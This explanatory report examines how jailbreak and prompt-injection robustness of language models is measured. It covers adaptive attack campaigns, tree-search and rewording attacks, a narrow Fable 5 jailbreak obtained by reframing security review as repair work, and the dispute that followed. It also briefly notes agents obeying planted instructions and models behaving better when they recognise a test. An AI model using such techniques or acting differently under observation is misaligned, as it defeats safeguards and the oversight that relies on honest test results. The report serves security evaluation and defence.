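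By this rule, the 720 failed injections that Trajectory Labs made against Claude would support a success rate below about 0.4%, and the 6,000 failed emails to the AI assistant with a secret would support one below 0.05%. But the 2,000 people who wrote those emails didn't choose their attacks at random, and many of them probably had the same ideas.

The rule assumes that the testers notice every success. If their judge misses half of the successful attacks, the true bound is twice as high. The system must also stay the same. Suppose a developer runs 300 attacks, repairs the weaknesses they exposed, and runs the same 300 again. A perfect score on the second run shows that the repairs work on those attacks, but the attacks are no longer a random sample, so the rule no longer applies.

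### Average attacks and the best attack

Even with a perfect judge and a frozen system, 3/*n* limits only the average success rate of the attacks the testers drew from, while an attacker looks for the best one. Suppose a collection holds a million attacks, of which exactly one works, every time. A test of 300 random draws has a 99.97% chance of missing it, and an attacker who tries the collection in random order will need about half a million attempts on average. If the attacker could learn from each failure which half of the remaining attacks contains the working one, 20 attempts would be enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

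A model's replies are less informative than that, but a partly successful jailbreak still gives hints about what to improve. Adaptive attacks use such hints or are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Static attacks come from a fixed list written beforehand.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with programs that repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result and revise the prompt. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a separate competition with a $20,000 prize fund, over 500 people attacked the defences by hand and got past all of them.

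The team had plenty of computing power and adjusted the attacks to each defence, and most of the defences were single layers from research papers. So the 90% is not an estimate for a commercial product with several layers. But it shows that the original near-zero scores were almost useless for predicting how the defences would fare against someone trying to beat them.

Repeated attempts on one target aren't independent either. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. Without extra safeguards, prompt injections against an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. The success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 85% within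 ten attempts. Presumably some of the test tasks were compromised almost immediately, while others resisted every attempt. An average rate describes neither group well, and an attacker who can choose the target will choose one that is easy to compromise.

### Thousands of copies of one trick

Companies often report how many attacks their system has survived. That number can be misleading even if every attack on the list is real. A list of 300 attacks might consist of ten tricks in thirty wordings each. If the wording never makes a difference, the testers have in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is 26% instead of 1%.

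This seems to happen in practice. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model in 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked much better: it broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, against 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

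The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection followed planted instructions in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The team had picked all 40 tasks because simple attacks could break them, and with so few tasks the gap could be chance. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried.

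They attribute this to attack programs reusing a trick once it works. Both programs had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore use only a handful of techniques.

The team's remedy, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack program an extra reward for finding a new technique. Models trained this way followed ready-made injections in under 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo. Attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Sorting by technique would also help a certifier, because a report of 300 attacks using 60 techniques is far more informative than a report of 7,000 attacks, but it can't reveal techniques that nobody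 has thought of.

### An automated campaign against three Claude models

The best recent comparison of static and adaptive attacks on leading models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The institute attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. It started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. No human expert took part in the attacks. An open-weight model with its refusal training removed wrote the prompts, and it had access only to the text that the Claude models returned.

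Five models from five companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them called the reply harmful. These are the success rates:

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: write several versions, keep the promising ones, branch from those | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
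| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The repeated-rewriting figures are less reliable than the others because Franco ran that attack on only part of the list.

Only 17 of 46,956 fixed disguises succeeded against Fable 5. A vendor who had drawn those attacks at random could have correctly certified a success rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Tree search against the same model succeeded more than a hundred times as often. Some of that difference arises because a whole search counts as one attempt, even though it can send a couple of dozen prompts. But an attacker can easily send that many, and around half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step.

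The results depended heavily on the judges. Of the 6,840 replies they examined, GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. For tree search and persuasion combined, Fable 5's rate is 2.72% under the four-of-five rule, 0.82% if all five judges must agree, and 4.45% if one is enough. Opus 4.8 looks safer than Fable 5.1 under the strict rules and slightly less safe under the two most lenient ones. Careless reading of the replies would have added another error, because in a manual sample of one group of confirmed jailbreaks, about a fifth began like a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content.

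People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic answered that it wasn't a real one. Testers should therefore write down what counts as a success before they start.

Franco also found that Fable 5 returned no reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree searches that got a reply, the jailbreak rates were almost the same, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes mostly from a higher refusal rate, not greater robustness. This distinction matters less for certification than for research, because an attacker who gets no reply has failed. How often Fable 5 refuses harmless requests matters more, but this campaign didn't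 measure that because it sent only harmful ones.

The newest of the three models did worst. A single persuasive rewording worked on Fable 5 in 0.42% of cases and on Fable 5.1 in 7.63%. Part of the increase may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1 and has not retested Fable 5 with it. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain. In the child safety category, however, the success rate of tree search roughly halved.

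In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is consistent with Franco's 1,282 confirmed jailbreaks of the same model, because many of those concerned fraud, insults or psychological manipulation. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had widened the safety margin of its classifiers, only about 1.2% of Franco's attempts succeeded. A buyer who read only one of the two documents would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

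### The scores in OpenAI's system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains some of the best injection scores any company has published. The main attacker in those tests was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find injections. In OpenAI's earlier test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. As recently as early 2025, Rando and colleagues described automated attacks as weaker than skilled people, so a failed automated attack is now better evidence of a strong defence than it was then.

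GPT-Red's indirect injections failed 99.79% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, up from 96.23% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so their success rate fell by a factor of about 18. Direct injections failed 99.99% of the time against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the earlier model's scores describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use, and the same applies to Astra's scores.

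A second reason for caution is that OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, and a model trained against one attacker should do well against that attacker. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models get nearly everything right, and it describes the direct test as saturated too. Once a test is saturated, a score of 99.99% may show that the test no longer contains difficult attacks, while people outside OpenAI still have some.

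An outside test by the security firm Gray Swan gave a much higher number. The firm selected 1,810 attacks from contests it had held earlier in 2026 and tried them on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% is 40 times the other figure for the same model, 0.21%. A salesperson could accurately quote either figure, but the lower one is an average per query, the higher one allows 15 attempts, and the attacks came from different sources.

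Gray Swan had also collected its attacks months before Astra's release, so nobody had written them with Astra in mind. The 8.5% therefore measures how well reused attacks work. An attacker who studied Astra for a week could use the same attacks and also write new ones.

OpenAI tested Astra for jailbreaks without the classifiers that guard it in production. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attack models had written to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that this makes the earlier models look worse than they are in ordinary use. It also exaggerates the improvement, because a new model that was just as weak in different places would still score better on prompts chosen for the old model's weaknesses. The same caution probably applies to OpenAI's separately published figures, which show Astra refusing 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing 59%.

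The card describes two ways to make such tests more informative. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In another test, attackers also new to Astra could change their strategy during a conversation. With a budget of *n* attempts, Astra passed only if it gave unsafe help in none of them. This measure is closer to what a certifier needs than an average, because it shows whether the attacker ever succeeds.

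Astra had no failures in some tests. In one, an agent came across a message board that urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of such results and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". One reason it gives is that the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

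### Measuring the hours

Success rates depend so heavily on the choice of attacks that some testers report the effort required instead. They let skilled people try any attack they like and record how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, one for a model's inputs and one for its outputs, shows the difference between the two measures. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an early 2025 test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, they cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. With a sample that large, the 4.4% figure is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, but only as a measure of how often those particular attacks work.

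In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get the protected model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Nobody could have predicted this from the 4.4% figure, because it doesn't measure what the best of several hundred people will come up with.

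There is a rule of three for hours as well. Suppose searchers find a universal jailbreak at a constant rate, which is the assumption behind Anderson's model of bug-hunting. If they have found none after *H* hours, the average time needed is at least *H*/3, with 95% confidence. Before the public challenge, 183 people had spent about 3,000 hours on a prototype of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That supports an average of at least 1,000 hours for people like them, which fits what happened in February. (The prototype had refused too many harmless requests, so the public was attacking a different version.)

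The UK AI Security Institute has used the same measure on several companies' models. In December 2025 it reported attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, they needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on the forbidden cybersecurity requests in the test.

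A single search gives only a rough measurement. Under the constant-rate assumption, one success after six hours is compatible with a true average anywhere between 1.6 and 237 hours. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is stronger evidence of a real difference, because if the two models had been equally hard to break, a gap that large in that direction would arise by chance only about once in 43 comparisons. The six hours for GPT-5.5 can't be compared directly with either number, because the safeguards tested in that search covered a different subject.

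The number of hours also depends on who is searching. The institute's experts have years of experience and know tricks from earlier models, and they sometimes get information from the developer that a criminal wouldn't have. But they stop after a few days or weeks, while criminals can continue for as long as the model is on sale and share what they find.

### What is getting harder

Attacks on the best-defended systems are becoming harder. The institute's times and the injection scores from Gray Swan and GPT-Red all suggest this, though each has a weakness. Fixed disguises, which once worked well, are now nearly useless against the Claude models that Franco tested. This matters even though some attacks still succeed, because someone who needs seven hours of expert work is more likely to give up or get caught than someone who needs ten minutes.

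The evidence doesn't support the further claim that at some point no attacks will be left. 3/*n* stays above zero however large *n* is. When the Security Institute published those times, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including the ones that took longer. The tests that produced perfect scores used attackers who stopped at a certain budget.

Expert hours may also become a poor measure of what an attack costs. The attacker in Franco's campaign was a model small enough to run on local hardware, and it needed no expert guidance. GPT-Red belongs to OpenAI, but others will be able to build something similar. If a program can do seven hours of an expert's work overnight for a few dollars, a model can become harder for people to break even as automated attacks on it get cheaper.

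Progress also isn't guaranteed from one version to the next, as Fable 5.1's results suggest. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes a more abrupt example from autumn 2026 in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, SecureBio asks a model for help getting around the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably not have noticed the gap.

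Testing is best at finding specific faults while there is still time to repair them, as it did here. But a certificate based on GPT-6 Astra's refusals would have been wrong about its successor within weeks. Even the same model can need two sets of results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Attack rates measured on one therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

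## What happened when a government asked for a model that could not be jailbroken?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two earlier products built on the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Officials acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Reporters summarized the officials' demand as guardrails that nobody could get around. Only an absolute certificate could show that a model has such guardrails, but Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks without that certificate.

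| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| June 26 | The department lets a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
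| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the model underlying Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. A universal jailbreak of those safeguards would therefore have given any user roughly the same cybersecurity capabilities as the partners.

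When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that somebody will probably find universal ones too. It repeated this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch successful ones by monitoring, so it stored customers' data for 30 days. Before the launch, its own staff, outside firms, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

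On the day of the launch, NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, announced Vassilev's flawed proof that every AI system has a prompt that makes it break its rules. Three days later, the department acted against a model because of such a prompt.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic shared Amazon's paper with Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security and set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 and other Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into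 scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic's description is similar, but it mentions one case in which the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same code, because testing a repair often requires attempting the attack it should stop.

Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the wording changed, so this was a jailbreak, though a narrow one. Moussouris argued that it wasn't a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Anthropic placed the jailbreak within the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It doesn't contradict the earlier tests, which showed only that the testers couldn't find a universal jailbreak in the time they had.

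### Was it a threat to national security?

The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review Amazon's findings. The NSA replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials felt they now had "proof".

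*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a post on X in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the decision. The guardrails separated the consumer product from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

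Anthropic answered that the technique had not unlocked those abilities. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight other models it listed, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic and Sacks were arguing about different things. Anthropic had measured what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. Eight other models can produce the same thing, so it is poor evidence of a special danger. Sacks was worried about what an attacker might get by taking the bypass further. His worry is reasonable, because attackers do build on partial successes, but it also needs evidence. On June 12 Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. If the NSA knew how to remove the guardrails altogether, it had a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic wrote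 on June 30 that nobody had discovered one.

Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, they asked the government to lift the controls and warned against taking the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. They wrote that nobody in their profession expects to end up with a "fully safe" system, and that research like Amazon's should lead to improvements, not bans. They wanted any regulation to rest on scientific evaluations and give companies time to fix problems.

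The signatures are weak evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. She had read it, but at Anthropic's request. The signatories could judge much better what defenders would lose, since many of them used such models in their work.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the export controls. In the letter imposing them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also upset officials by adding about 50 organisations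 to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the decision (CyberScoop). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

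### What did officials ask for?

WIRED summed up the government's position as a demand for guardrails that are impossible to circumvent, and Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts of the same demand. Taken literally, the demand covers every possible input, and neither Anthropic nor the government had any way to show that a model met it.

The requests reported from June 12 were narrower. Officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Sacks described the same choice and called the issue serious but easy to resolve, which suggests he did not see it as a demand for perfection.

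Lutnick's formal order contained neither demand, but required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the two models. US export law counts giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company therefore had to satisfy officials without a written standard for how well the safeguards had to work.

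Some of the criticism came close to demanding a model that could not be jailbroken. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Every developer of a powerful chatbot knows its own product can be jailbroken. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The testing record supports that prediction if the rule applied to every developer.

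Officials did not plan to apply the rule to everyone. One told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Models at that level or above would have to go through the administration. The rule would have affected only one company in June, but it would apply to more companies as their models improved.

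### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Officials told reporters they had spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade the company. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic first responded that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing.

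People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. They said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take the models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

These accounts are partly compatible. According to White House and administration officials, Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment to pull the model. An official who believed the public had access to a cyberweapon could take that as a refusal, while a company that had not seen the government's evidence could consider it an ordinary first response. The deadline also left little time to fix the model. Anthropic later needed more than two weeks to produce safeguards that satisfied the government, so in practice the choice that afternoon was whether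 to withdraw the model.

The parties also disagree about whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval, but a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. A signed authorization to operate, like those federal agencies need for their own computers, would have settled who had agreed to what.

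### What ended the dispute

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) relies on a US official's account of what followed. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, told the company that the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made more changes, which the heads of the various agencies gradually approved.

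The main technical change was a new classifier, trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This resembles a statistical certificate but lacks most of the required parts. Anthropic gave no number of attempts and no confidence level, and the figure covers only the one technique it trained the classifier to stop. The figure shows that the repair worked, but not how the classifier would do against an attacker who adapted to it. Even an attacker who kept to the original technique might get past it by trying often enough.

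The repair also made Fable 5 less useful. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and she was right. She had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it, which was too pessimistic for this one technique. After the model returned, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

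The second piece of evidence was government testing. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Oddly, this praise includes the old safeguards, which the government had considered weak enough to justify taking the model away from everyone. "Strong" is also hard to use as a certificate because it specifies neither an attacker nor a success rate.

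The rest of the settlement consisted of promises. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three that Lutnick mentioned in a letter to the company:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic published a more detailed list of its promises. It would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also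 began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Nobody outside the government can tell how much each change or assurance influenced the decision to lift the export restrictions. Lutnick's public statement referred only to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which of them had persuaded officials.

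The government did not receive an absolute certificate, however. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks and that it expected people to find more in its models. The government let Fable 5 return anyway. This resembles an authorization to operate. Officials accepted a system with known weaknesses on the basis of tests and continuing duties, and they can withdraw their permission.

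### Testing since the restoration

The settlement covered one company, and others soon faced similar requests. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners before full release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. Both companies asked for a fixed procedure instead of model-by-model decisions.

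Ten days before the government acted against Fable 5, President Trump had already signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

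On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

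Without the metrics, outsiders can't tell whether a model passes because testers found few jailbreaks, because the ones they found were minor, or because the developer promised to fix them. The framework is unlikely to require immunity to jailbreaks, since developers have continued to release powerful models that have them, such as Fable 5.1, to the public.

The testers' independence is uncertain too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office. This doesn't prove that anyone has influenced a test, but the White House had been a party to the dispute over Fable 5. A buyer would have more reason to trust the results if the testers published their methods and did not answer to the White House.

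## How much does it matter if the defences are strong?

When US officials let Fable 5 back on sale, they accepted a model that its developer expected people to jailbreak. Whether that was reasonable depends on how hard the attacks are and what a successful one achieves. Knowing that some attack exists doesn't distinguish a system that anyone can break in a minute from one that only a government could break after a year of work.

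### A thousand attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

An attacker with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly break the weaker system but has only a 1% chance of breaking the stronger one, though neither system could honestly be certified as free of prompt injection and jailbreaks.

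If each attempt has a 0.001% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1,000 people make 1,000 attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. The developer of a popular model should therefore expect a successful attack, while a small firm whose email assistant attracts one such attacker will probably never see one.

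Real attempts are not independent, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed, and an attacker who finds a technique that always works can keep using it. The formula is still useful for seeing how much a lower success rate helps the defender.

### Bans and alarms

A provider that bans attackers can stop them before they reach a thousand attempts. Suppose the provider notices a share *d* of failed attempts and bans the account each time. Every attempt then succeeds, fails and leads to a ban, or fails unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance that an account succeeds before the provider bans it is

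*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

With *d* at 10%, the results are:

| Success rate per attempt | 1,000 attempts without bans | One account, with bans | Ten accounts, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 9.2% | 62% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

So even a monitor that misses nine out of ten failed attacks helps a lot if new accounts are hard to get. Against the stronger system, an attacker would need about 6,900 accounts for a 50% chance of success.

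Bans work less well against prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need an account with the provider. The attacker can email the planted text to the victim, and a new email address is free. But the company that runs the assistant can still watch for failed attacks. David C recommends logging the model's tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an injection and their early attempts may show up as failed calls.

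Monitoring can also catch attacks that have already succeeded. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered through monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Hacking into a network takes many steps, so banning the attacker halfway through can prevent much of the harm, but a ban doesn't help if the attacker wanted only one answer and already has it.

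Companies are also wary of banning legitimate users. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million customers are attackers, and a monitor flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. The monitor flags 990 attackers and about 10,000 legitimate users. The provider then has to investigate each case or accept that more than 90% of the users it bans are legitimate.

### Layers with the same blind spot

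Now suppose an attack has to get past a classifier that checks the request, the model's own refusal training and a classifier that checks the answer. Each layer misses 1% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, all three miss only one attack in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of success is 0.1%.

But suppose that half of the attacks each layer misses also get past the other two, perhaps because they use a style that none of the three detects. Each layer on its own still misses 1% of attacks, but together they now miss 0.5%, which is 5,000 times as many as before. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts rises to 99.3%.

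Such blind spots are plausible because most of these layers are language models trained in similar ways. Researchers in Italy got around the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing requests as elaborate verse, according to The Star. An Anthropic spokesperson told the same reporters that bypassing one of Claude's layers "doesn't bypass the others". This can be true even if the layers share some weaknesses, because an attack that beats one layer may be more likely than the average attack to beat the next but still fail.

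A certifier should therefore measure how many of the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the second, and how many of those beat the third. Multiplying the layers' separate scores is not enough, because the same attack may beat several layers. Layers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. For example, a spending limit enforced by ordinary software doesn't depend on interpreting text, so a jailbreak written as a poem can't get around it.

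### When an attack costs more than it yields

A defence can be good enough without being perfect, because few people would spend $10,000 to steal $5,000. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which cost $10 at a success rate of 1% and $10,000 at 0.001%. If the provider also bans accounts as above, and a new account costs $20, the average costs rise to about $230 and $210,000. A thief who hopes to take $5,000 from somebody's bank account would attack only the weaker system.

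Vassilev recommends aiming for this. In its announcement, NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the safeguards after each discovery, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Repairing flaws quickly matters because attackers can reuse them. An attacker who spends $210,000 developing a technique that steals $5,000 per victim would make a large profit from a thousand victims. If the company notices and repairs the flaw after 20 victims, the attacker has collected only $100,000 and made a loss. Vassilev warns that attackers who find a flaw in one company's system usually soon exploit it in other companies' systems that share it, so those companies need the repair too.

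The economic argument is weaker against attackers who don't want money. A terrorist group may be willing to spend everything it has on an attack that yields no profit, so deterring it requires a cost higher than it can afford, not just higher than what it would gain. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks. A state with a weapons programme has a much larger budget. No realistic cost will deter every such attacker, but a high cost reduces how many can try.

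### What a hundred successes would do

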